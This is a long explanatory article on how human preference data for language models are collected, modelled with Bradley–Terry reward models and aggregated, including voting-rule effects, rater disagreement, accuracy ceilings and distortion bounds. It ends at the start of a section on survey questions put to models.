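# Predicting what people prefer in language model text: surveys, votes, comparisons and user behaviour as evidence

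## Evaluating, predicting and training: three kinds of research on human preferences

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. The text a person gives the model is the prompt, and the text it produces is the response. A model could answer almost any prompt in many ways, and people prefer some answers to others. Developers collect records of these preferences and use them to change how models write. Other researchers use similar records, or people's online posts, to work out what people care about. Others give moral dilemmas and questionnaires to the models themselves to see what opinions appear in the responses.

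Studies of human preferences share a vocabulary and sometimes data, so it is easy to mistake one kind of result for another. Predicting which values a person holds, or a text expresses, is a different task from predicting which of two responses a person will choose, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. For example, someone who knows that a woman values loyalty above fairness can probably guess her view of a colleague who reports a friend for theft, but knowing this helps little in guessing which of two explanations of compound interest she will like better.

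### Preferences and values

A preference here is a person's ranking of one text above another, for whatever reason. The preferred text may be truer, kinder or just longer. A value is a fairly stable principle by which a person judges many situations, such as fairness or loyalty. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) defines values as "commonly accepted answers to why some option is desirable in the ethical sense". Researchers usually get preferences from raters, people they ask to judge or compare responses. If researchers then use these judgments to train a language model, they call that model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action, which for a language model is the next piece of text.

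The literature has not distinguished preferences from values. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers and found preferences defined as practical usefulness, stylistic taste and principles of behaviour. Definitions of values ranged from acceptable social conduct to decisions that are unlikely to do harm. Popular training goals such as "helpful, honest and harmless" mix the two. Kirk and colleagues want the terms separated because users may object more to a model that offends their values than to one that does not suit their taste. The distinction also matters for prediction. A value applies across situations, so measuring it once gives researchers some evidence about new topics. A preference between two responses may depend on the use of a bulleted list, in which case it helps predict only preferences about other bulleted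 lists.

PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between crowdworkers and language models from late 2023, gives some idea of how people weigh helpfulness and accuracy against a match with their own values. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how important various qualities of a model were to them. Helpfulness and relevance averaged 89.6, and factual, informative answers 88.7. Reflecting the participant's own values or cultural perspective averaged 54.2, the lowest of the seven qualities analysed. Values may still play a substantial part in choices, because when the same people later explained why they had picked a particular response, the match with their values averaged 67 as a reason. But about 60% of those conversations were by design about values or controversial topics, which may have raised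 that figure.

### Stated and revealed preference

Researchers in economics and marketing have long distinguished between stated preferences, which are what people call important, and revealed preferences, which are what they pick. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. It describes stated preferences as reflections of ideals, intentions or what sounds socially desirable, and revealed preferences as what shows in behaviour under real constraints and trade-offs. For example, a user who writes "keep it brief" in a chatbot's settings but regularly picks the longer answer has a stated preference for brevity and a revealed preference for longer answers.

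Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people's choices or their written instructions better predict what they will choose next, though with gambles and not with text. In their online experiment, 267 adults in the United States chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, with real money at stake. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's 13 choices and another copy the participant's instructions, and had both predict the participant's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices got 74% right, and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of predictions from the instructions.

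The difference is small, and it seems to come more from people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words than from the limits of written instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, an agent that followed them did about as well as one that had seen the choices. The difference also varied from person to person. Choices were the better guide for about half the participants, instructions were better for about a quarter, and the two were equally good for the rest. When asked to pick one of the two agents, participants chose the more accurate one about as often as they would have by chance.

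The PRISM data are more relevant than choices between lotteries, because two responses to a prompt can differ in many more ways than two lotteries can. After the questionnaire, each participant held several conversations. Up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt to estimate how scores varied with features of the text. Length had the strongest association, though nobody had asked participants about it. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The researchers then tested whether people who called a quality important also rewarded it more in their scores. They measured each quality by counting something in the text, such as phrases of caution for safety, or numbers and names for factual content. The average effect was 0.09 points, too small to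 distinguish from zero.

A second analysis of the same data provides evidence against concluding that people do not know what they want. Chen and colleagues replaced the countable features with other participants' impressions of how safe or creative the model behind each response was. Priorities and ratings then corresponded, with an average effect of 0.85 points. People who cared about creativity gave relatively high scores to models that others found creative. The comparison was not in the original analysis plan, so it needs repeating on new data, but a plausible explanation is that the counts were weak measures of these qualities. Phrases of caution, for example, had almost no relation to how safe a response seemed to its reader. Concrete requests were also a better guide than abstract priorities. Participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight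 in others.

In the same study, information about the person did little to help predict individual choices. It raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everybody likes, with no personal information in it, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

Chen and colleagues count ratings as revealed preferences, and many people in the field use the term that way. An economist might object that Ellis and Huang's participants won or lost money by their choices, while a rater who scores a response carelessly loses nothing. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of which tasks twenty AI models from ten providers prefer, applies a stricter standard. It counts the models' choices as revealed preferences because each model then had to perform the task it had chosen. By that standard, a rater's judgment falls between a stated and a revealed preference. It answers a researcher's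 question, as a stated preference does, but it concerns two concrete texts rather than an abstract quality. What people do with a response they needed for their own purposes is closer to what economists mean by a revealed preference.

### How the 2023 review sorted its papers

The division of the field into evaluating, predicting and training comes from a review by Kirk and colleagues, and understanding the review's numbers requires knowing how its papers were chosen. The authors searched paper titles in the main archive of computational linguistics conferences and the language section of a large preprint server, up to 17 February 2023. A title had to contain at least two words from a list that included "human", "value", "moral", "feedback", "preferences", "alignment" and "harm". This produced 187 hits, or 175 without duplicates. Two of the authors read the abstracts and introductions and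 kept a paper if its goal was to fit AI systems to human preferences or values, it dealt mainly with language, and it contained empirical work. Fifty-seven papers met all three conditions. The authors then applied the same conditions to 72 papers cited in the first set, a step known as snowballing, and kept 38 more, for a total of 95.

To check consistency, both readers judged the same 70 papers and agreed on 82% of them, then discussed and refined the conditions. That agreement is respectable but less impressive than it sounds. About a third of the papers from the title search were included, and two readers who each included a third at random would still agree on some 56%. The authors acknowledge that they consistently found it hard to decide which papers were on topic. They at first gave opposite verdicts on two papers that apply similar methods to machine translation, because translation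 looks like an objective task until one considers style. The 82% covers only whether a paper belonged in the review. For everything recorded afterwards, including which group a paper went into, the two readers relied on a shared form and frequent check-ins.

That form, the code book, allowed one contribution type per paper: evaluate, predict, train or other. If a paper did two of these, the coders chose the one they judged dominant. They classified 14 papers as evaluate, 9 as predict and 72 as train. Kirk and colleagues reviewed only the train papers in depth, 22 from before the era of large language models and 50 from within it. They covered the other 23 papers in two paragraphs of an appendix, where they named 8 of the predict papers and 13 of the evaluate papers.

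The nine papers on predicting preferences are a poor estimate of how much research tries to do this. The search found papers whose titles mention humans, values or feedback. A paper on forecasting which forum answer will get the most votes could easily have none of these words in its title, and would then be included only if another paper in the set had cited it.

### Why the groups differ in method

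Kirk and colleagues say they sorted the research into these groups to limit their review to work that changes models. They do not argue that the field must divide this way, but their definitions imply differences in method, which the table sets out on four points.

| | Evaluate | Predict | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | An existing model: its capabilities, ethics or worldview | People, through what they write or like | A model that they are trying to improve |
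| Typical data | Questions, dilemmas and dialogues, often with reference answers | Posts, arguments and other human writing, with labels for moral content | Comparisons, ratings, edits, model answers written by people, forum votes |
| What comes out | A benchmark, and scores on it | A specialised classifier | A general model that writes text |
| What counts as success | The test measures what it is meant to measure and tells models apart | The classifier gives unseen texts the labels that people would give | People prefer the new model's responses to the old one's |

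Some of these cells come directly from the review. Its definition of evaluate covers tests of capabilities, ethics and worldviews. Its definition of predict specifies social media data and specialised models "not intended for other downstream generative or classification tasks". Its definition of train gives the aim as a general notion of text that people prefer or value, and the review adds that researchers often compare differently trained models by how often one beats another in human judgments. The success criteria for evaluate and predict, and the data for evaluate, are inferences from these definitions and the papers in each group.

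Whether a person may break a promise to spare a friend embarrassment is a moral question that the three kinds of research would study differently. In evaluation, researchers ask a model the question and record its answer. The pattern across many such answers is the model's worldview, a term that doesn't imply the model believes anything. In prediction, researchers collect what people have written about promises and train a classifier to recognise when a text appeals to loyalty. In training, they have the policy (the model being trained) write two pieces of advice to the friend, ask raters which is better, and adjust the policy toward the advice the raters prefer.

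An error then means something different in each case. A classifier that detects loyalty in a text where human readers see none is wrong, at least if the readers agree with one another. A model whose output approves of breaking the promise is wrong only relative to some standard, which the researcher has to defend. For the advice, researchers only count which responses raters preferred, so no response counts as an error, and raters may have preferred the winning advice because it was warmer or better laid out. A model can therefore have a high win rate even if it cannot predict at all what the raters think about promises.

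### Where the groups overlap

The review acknowledges in a footnote that its groups overlap, since anyone who trains a model on preferences also evaluates the result. The way it assigns studies to groups shows that the overlap goes further than this.

*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used 133 million pairs of feedback data from Reddit to build a ranker, a model that scores a possible reply to a comment by how much reaction it is likely to get. The ranker does not write replies itself. It was tested on whether it picked the reply with more feedback out of a pair. By the table above, its data and this test would make it a predictor, but Kirk and colleagues put it under "train". This is probably because the ranker was meant to help a dialogue system choose among machine-written replies, and the definition of "predict"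 excludes models with such further uses. The placement thus depends on what a model is for, so two models that do the same thing can end up in different groups.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) was classified under "evaluate". It collected some 32,000 personal anecdotes from Reddit, together with readers' verdicts on who was in the wrong, and asked models to forecast how the verdicts would divide. The paper presents this work as a first step toward models that "predict communities' ethical judgments", and its data come from social media, as the definition of "predict" requires. But each paper could have only one category, and *Scruples* apparently went under "evaluate" because it is also a benchmark that existing models did badly on.

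The work on values in arguments is the hardest to justify classifying as we do. The 2022 paper by Kiesel and colleagues, which sets out a taxonomy of values and a dataset of 5,270 arguments for automatically detecting the values behind them, is under predict. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023), which enlarged the dataset to 9,324 arguments, is under evaluate. The two papers share a task, about half of the arguments and all six of the original researchers, but the larger dataset was used in a public competition that ranked teams' systems. The earlier paper also doesn't fit the definition of predict very well. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report that 5,020 of its arguments came from a collection that crowdworkers wrote for and against set topics, not from social media.

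The division can still be useful, but a paper's label reflects how its authors framed and packaged the work more than what their model computes.

The contents of the predict group also differ from what its name suggests. The eight papers named in the appendix detect moral content in tweets, adapt such detection to shifts in morality, infer values and ethics from social media posts, connect taste in music with moral values, link events and entities to moral values in knowledge databases, or find the values behind arguments. Nearly all start from something a person has written or liked and attach a moral or value label to it. Going by the review's descriptions, they predict values in the sense used above, and none predicts which of two model responses a person will choose.

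The review contains many forecasts of that second kind, but they are in the train group. Kirk and colleagues describe the usual way of training on feedback in four steps: start with a language model, have crowdworkers compare its outputs, train a reward model on the comparisons so that better outputs get higher scores, and train the policy to write text that scores well. The reward model is a predictor of human preference. Because the paper also delivers an improved policy, the whole paper is coded as train, and the reward model is not counted as a forecast.

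Later work has blurred the remaining boundary, between evaluating and training. Social scientists have long used questionnaires to study people's values, and researchers have recently adapted these questionnaires to test language models. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses answers to such questionnaires to retrain a model, then tests it on questions held back from training and on separate tests of behaviour. Because the held-back questions come from the same questionnaires as the training material, a good result on them could mean that the model has merely learned to fill in questionnaires of this type, which is presumably why the paper includes the behavioural tests.

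### Surveys that follow the pipeline

Surveys since 2023 have mostly stopped sorting whole papers by contribution and instead follow the stages of using feedback, from collecting it to changing a model with it. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) goes through five stages: the source of the feedback, its format, the modelling of preferences, the use of the resulting signal, and the evaluation of the finished model. Its definition of preference learning covers both learning and predicting human preferences from feedback data to assist decisions, so it combines work that the older division separated. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into collection, reward modelling and usage. Under usage it lists three jobs for a reward model: selecting training data, supplying the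 signal during training, and ranking finished responses so that the user sees the best one. The Reddit ranker, which is hard to classify as either prediction or training, fits the third job.

A paper can appear at several stages in such a scheme, so nobody has to choose a single place for it. The scheme also shows how indirect much "human" feedback is. Jiang and colleagues distinguish judgments by people, judgments by other language models, and what they call inductive biases, which are rules of thumb used in place of a judgment. They count forum votes as inductive biases because the researcher has to assume that people prefer the answer with more votes. Kirk and colleagues had earlier classed the same sort of data as implicit feedback and noted that forum users become raters without knowing it. The two descriptions are compatible, but Jiang and colleagues state the assumption explicitly,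 which makes it easier for a reader to question.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, sorts feedback first by its form, which may be an ordering (this response is better than that one), a score, or a comment or correction in words. It separately classifies the source as explicit human judgment, implicit human behaviour, another model, or an automatic check such as running a piece of code. Keeping form and source apart is useful because a choice between two responses looks the same in a data file whether a paid rater or a language model made it. The survey also analyses one dataset with all three forms of feedback. Simple choices carried most of the information needed to recover the raters' combined preference, while scores and comments added little. This is less surprising given that the target was itself a preference.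 The survey also reports that comments help more when the aim is narrower, such as finding the step at which a chain of reasoning goes wrong.

The pipeline leaves out research that does not feed into training. Jiang and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean finding out whether a trained model does what people intend, so a study of the political opinions a model expresses fits no obvious stage. A classifier that finds appeals to loyalty in tweets doesn't either, unless someone uses its output as a reward.

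## How choices between texts become scores, and what the scores leave out

A record of human choices contains pairs of responses, each labelled with the one the rater picked. To rank new responses or train a policy, developers need a score for each response, including those nobody has rated. Most developers calculate these scores from choices using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. It works well when raters broadly agree, but when they don't, using it amounts to settling their disagreement by a voting rule.

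### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives every item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, raters pick A three times in four. It is easier to train a program whose output can be any number, so developers write each strength as e^r, where the score r may be negative. The chance of A winning is then e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives the usual form:

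P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted chance that a person chooses one text over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the first text scores 1 point higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher.

Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the rater's choice. For one pair, the loss is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). Suppose the model scores A at 2.5 and B at 1.5. The difference of 1 gives A a 0.73 probability of being preferred, so the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A. If the rater picks B, which had a probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Each training step moves the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the text the rater rejected, so they move almost three times as far when the rater picks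 B.

If 70% of raters pick A and 30% pick B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, which gives A the same 70% probability of being picked. For a single pair, the score difference therefore reflects how divided the raters were, but not why. They may all have found the choice difficult, or two groups may each have found it easy and chosen differently.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, worked out what must be true of raters for the formula to hold. Every response must have one true value, and each rater must add a personal bias to it and pick the response with the higher total. The difference between a rater's biases for the two responses must follow the same logistic curve, which resembles the normal curve, for every pair. Using the normal curve instead gives an older model by the psychologist Louis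 Thurstone, and it makes little difference which of the two a developer uses. The assumption that all disagreement is noise around one shared value is more demanding.

### A language model that returns a score

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each one. Normally a final layer turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a single score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score highly on such a model. *Reward Modeling*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on RLHF, describes how the reward model itself is trained. The developer runs the prompt through the network with the chosen response and then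 with the rejected one, subtracts one score from the other and computes the loss above. Developers usually go through the data only once, because reward models overfit easily. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the same loss and the same kind of output layer for models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Starting from a trained language model also makes up for a shortage of comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models, had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models when Sun and colleagues wrote, or more than 26,000 for each model. In data for reward models, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its score separately. A reward model can still be trained on such data because similar texts have similar hidden states, so a choice about one response also changes the scores of others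 like it. Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons a network's score differences approach the true ones, assuming that each text has a true value and that this value changes smoothly with the text's numerical representation.

Raters sometimes rank several responses to one prompt, which gives more comparisons for less reading. Lambert cites InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent. The reward model overfitted when the developers spread the pairs through the training data, so they put all pairs from a prompt into one training step.

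Because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, a developer could add 10 to all the scores for one prompt without changing any prediction. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for an answer about tax therefore doesn't mean that the poem is the better response. This doesn't matter when choosing among responses to one prompt, but it can distort averages of scores across prompts.

In practice the scores seem less arbitrary than this. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) took 4,000 prompts, drew 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the scores from a reward model. They then predicted these averages from the prompt alone. For one reward model, a simple linear predictor explained between 46% and 59% of the variation on new prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses.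 They suspect that training on many prompts with few responses each pushes a reward model toward a common scale, but call this speculation. Predictable scores may still not be comparable across prompts, since a reward model that added two points to every response about cookery would also be predictable. Putting the scores on a common scale would require comparisons between responses to different prompts.

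### What the scores do when raters disagree

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A over B over C, and the other 40% rank them B over C over A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its average win rate is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 0.7. C averages 0.2. If raters compare every pair equally often, the scores with the lowest loss are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. B gets the highest score, although a majority of raters prefers A to each of the other two responses.

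| Comparison | Raters who choose the first response | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three fitted probabilities are wrong, but each response's fitted average matches its true average win rate. A's fitted chances of 42% and 78%, for example, average 60%, which is its true win rate. The averages must match when the loss is at its lowest, because if a response's fitted average were below its true one, raising its score would reduce the loss further. A higher score always means a higher fitted average, so the scores rank the responses by their average win rates.

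That order is the result of a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for raters whose preferences differ. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs that come up equally often, and scores that can each take any value independently of the others. A real reward model doesn't meet the last condition, because changing one response's score also changes the scores of similar texts. The theorem therefore describes the order the loss favours more than the order a given reward model will produce.

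*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the condition about pairs. If some responses come up more often than others, but independently of one another, the scores follow a win rate weighted by frequency. In the example, if A and B are equally common, B comes first when C makes up more than a fifth of the responses, and A comes first when C makes up less. The winner can therefore change with the frequency of C, which nobody puts first, even though the raters' preferences stay the same. A language model often produces many paraphrases of one answer, so the frequency of C may depend on little more than how the developer sampled responses. Comparing each substantively different answer equally often would remove the problem, if developers could reliably tell which responses are paraphrases of the same answer.

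Halpern and colleagues also say that the Borda count favours a response acceptable to nearly everyone over one that some people love and others hate. This may be what a developer wants from a product with many users, though critics of the rule complain that it rewards blandness. Many developers collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. This routine cleaning step changes the rule again. In the example, it turns 60% for A into 100%, and A moves to first place.

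Raters who understood this scoring could change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of the Borda count, and that reward models share it.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat differences between raters as one case of a wider problem they call "hidden context", which covers anything that affects a choice but that the reward model never receives, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. In their main illustration, a company trains a chatbot to advise American school leavers on college admission, and asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer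 to read something else, but a minority needs the information badly. Training on these comparisons makes the chatbot leave the information out, although including it would do more good on average.

Disagreement doesn't always have this effect. They also prove that the scores rank responses by average value if the variation between raters has the same distribution for every response, is independent across responses, and can tip close choices either way. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet the first condition because opinions vary far more about one response than about the others.

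A developer can't tell from comparisons alone which case applies. In the A, B and C example, suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value of A is then 0.60 and of B 0.94, so the fitted scores correctly put B first. Now suppose the majority values B at only 0.1, and the minority is nearly indifferent, with B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. Every rater would make the same choices, so the fitted scores would still put B first, but A now averages 0.92 and B 0.46. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values if it takes in only single comparisons without their context, however many, and returns one fixed set of scores.

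Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response would help protect minorities, if one rater's "much better" means roughly what another's does. Developers have tried this for a different reason. According to Lambert, Meta used the strength of the preference as a margin in Llama 2, so that the chosen response had to outscore the rejected one by more when the rater's preference was strong. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the gains shrank as training grew. Those gains were in the quality of the model, so they are little evidence of whether the margin protected minorities.

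Recording the context would help as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens without it, using a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the labels, raters chose the more helpful response, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the labels has no information about which question each rater was answering. The researchers took jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer, and paired a safe response with a harmful one. A reward model scored the harmful response higher for 52% of the prompts when trained only on the helpfulness labels, 25% when trained on both sets, and 4% when trained only on the harmlessness labels. However, the model trained only on harmlessness labels was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response to an ordinary prompt.

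They then trained reward models to return a spread of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by the bottom of the spread, which penalises those that raters disagree about. In the better of two versions, the harmful response ranked higher for 13% of the prompts. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary reward model. The improvement came entirely from ranking by the bottom of the spread. When the researchers ranked by the average instead, the harmful response ranked higher for 32% of the prompts, which was worse than with ordinary scores.

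### The accuracy ceiling

Researchers usually judge a reward model by how often it gives the higher score to the response that a rater chose. If 70% of raters prefer A on every pair, a predictor that doesn't know who is choosing can be right at most 70% of the time, by always picking A. A reward model with 70% accuracy might therefore be mediocre or perfect, depending on how much raters differ. A perfect one will match individual raters' choices more often than raters match each other's. In this example, two raters picked at random both choose A with probability 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time.

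When many raters judge each pair, researchers can compute the ceiling by averaging the majority's share across pairs. When they know only how often two raters agree, they can only bound it. If raters agree 75% of the time and split in the same proportion on every pair, the ceiling is about 85%. If they are instead unanimous on half of the pairs and split 50-50 on the rest, the ceiling is 75%. For any rate of agreement, the ceiling is always at least that rate and at most the value it would have if every pair had the same split. Measured agreement varies a good deal between datasets, as the section on comparisons from human raters describes.

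A model trained with the usual loss may not reach the accuracy ceiling even with unlimited data. For A, B and C the ceiling is 73%, the average of 60%, 60% and 100%. The fitted scores put B above A, so they predict only 40% of the choices between A and B correctly, and overall accuracy is 67%. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would reach the ceiling. Training doesn't produce that order because the loss penalises inaccurate probabilities, and scores in that order would fit the other two comparisons worse.

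A predictor can exceed the ceiling if it has information about the rater. In this example, knowing which camp a rater belongs to would raise accuracy to 100%, which is why reward models for individuals are attractive. But people also contradict themselves, and knowing a person's tastes doesn't predict these slips. Asking the same rater the same question twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from such inconsistency.

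The ceiling also depends on which pairs researchers choose. Sun and colleagues calculate how often labels match the true order when a rater compares two responses from the same language model, assuming the responses' values are normally distributed. With moderately reliable raters and responses of similar quality, about 67% of the labels are correct, so even a reward model that scored every response at its true value would match only that share. More careful raters or more varied responses raise the figure, to 84% in the best case they list. They recommend comparing responses to different prompts, which differ more in value on average, and prove that this makes labels more accurate if the values for each prompt follow a symmetric curve with one peak. But a rater comparing responses to different prompts, such as a good poem and a passable answer about tax, may end up judging the prompts instead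 of the responses.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend Bradley–Terry scores on the ground that many uses don't require accurate probabilities. In best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models, a developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Doubling every score would not change which response is kept, because only the order matters. A reward model that predicts raters' choices well will get the order right, provided that raters are right more often than not about which response is truly better, and more often the further apart the two are in quality. On this view, Bradley–Terry is one of several workable methods. Another is an ordinary classifier that learns to predict, from a response alone, whether it won its comparison.

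Their formal guarantee applies only to a model that matches more than 85% of the raters' labels, which is above the ceiling in every case they calculate. The idea behind it applies more widely. If a true order exists and raters lean toward it on every pair, a predictor that learns the majority's choice on each pair will recover that order however noisy the labels are. The defence fails for raters like those who disagree about A, B and C, because they have no shared order to make errors about. There are no correct scores in that case until someone decides how to weigh the two camps.

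Training a policy also requires accurate gaps between scores, not just the right order. Developers usually reward the policy for high scores and penalise it for drifting away from the model it started as. Halpern and colleagues show that, ideally, such training multiplies the original probability of each response by the exponential of a constant times its score. The constant sets how strongly the training favours high scores. If it is 1 and one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7. Doubling every score would keep the order the same but raise that factor to 7.4, so an error in the size of a gap changes what the policy writes.

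### Preferences that go in a circle

Scores can't represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people choose between gambles this way. They took the larger prize when two gambles had similar odds, but the safer gamble when the odds were far apart. A series of small steps toward larger prizes therefore led them to a gamble they liked less than the first. A rater could do the same with texts by picking the more detailed of two responses unless it was clearly less accurate.

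A group's preferences can be circular even when no member's are. If a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This is Condorcet's paradox. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal for all three texts, so they give each text a 50% chance of winning any comparison, whereas predicting the majority choice for each pair would be right 67% of the time.

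Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of the odds on each pair equals a difference between scores, so the values from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero. If they don't, no single score per response can reproduce the preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this sum to measure the mismatch. The sum is about 2.1 in the three-way circle. It is also nonzero in the 60/40 example, even though A beats both of its rivals and the preferences don't form a circle.

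One remedy is to stop giving each response a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which represents each response by several numbers and computes a preference directly for each pair. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the result, but the results for three pairs don't have to fit a single ranking, so the model can represent a circle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Finding such a circle still requires raters to compare all three pairs.

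A developer who can predict which response raters will prefer in every pair must still choose what the policy should write. Nash learning from human feedback treats this choice as a game between two policies, where the winner is the one whose response raters prefer. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-way circle, this policy writes A, B and C equally often. With the 60/40 raters, it always writes A.

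### How much satisfaction can be lost

Either rule can choose badly for the 60/40 raters. If the majority strongly prefers A, the Borda count still chooses B, which gives people half the average value they could have had. If the majority barely prefers A, Nash learning still chooses A, which loses over a third of the achievable value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large such losses can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means people might get half of the achievable value.

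Each of their raters values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula, so raters sometimes pick the response they like less. These errors make the results more optimistic, because people contradict slight preferences much more often than strong ones, which gives the win rates some information about strength of preference. If raters never made such errors, the distortion of the Borda count would have no limit.

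Even so, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose raters would choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. Suppose also that 19% of them value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second chooses against it 61% of the time, so every comparison splits evenly. Yet A has an average value of 0.19 and every other response 0.08, so a developer who can't identify A loses more than half of the available value. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many responses to choose from, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.3 for raters this reliable.

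Nash learning achieves that limit. RLHF does worse, with a distortion above 2.3 and at most about 5.5 if the policy can move any distance from its starting model. When the policy must stay close to that model, as in practice, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with the reliability of the raters. The same results hold for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

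The proof of the exponential result depends on a case in which most comparisons involve a response C that the original model almost never writes. The scores of A and B then reflect mainly how each does against C, so they can come out in the wrong order, even though the policy can realistically choose only between A and B. Developers who reuse comparisons of another model's responses risk a similar problem. Those who compare responses from the model they are about to train may avoid it, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. They show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee, if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other, as when a developer deliberately matches strong responses with strong ones.

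All of these are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited comparisons, so they don't show how much real users lose. They also concern only the average, so a method with low distortion could still serve a small group badly. The proof suggests collecting several comparisons from each person and recording which ones came from the same person. A's enthusiasts would then stand out as people who nearly always choose A. The developer would also need a method that uses this information, because RLHF and Nash learning both discard it by pooling everyone's choices into one win rate for each pair.

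## Survey questions put to models to assess their worldviews

Researchers who study a model's worldview want to know whose opinions its answers resemble. This differs from reward modelling, which predicts which response people will choose. The researchers usually take their questions from opinion surveys. Pollsters have already published how thousands of people answered these questions, so researchers can ask a model the same ones and measure how far its answers are from those of a country or group.

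### From a survey question to an agreement score

Suppose a survey asks how much people worry about something, with four options from "not at all" to "a great deal". Of the people surveyed, 10% choose the first option, 20% the second, 40% the third and 30% the fourth. The researcher gives the model the same question, with the options labelled A to D, and works out how likely the model is to give each answer. Some developers let outsiders see the probability of each possible next token, so the researcher can read off the probabilities of the four letters. For other models, the researcher asks the question many times and counts the answers. Suppose the model's probabilities for A to D are 0%, 0%, 20% and 80%.

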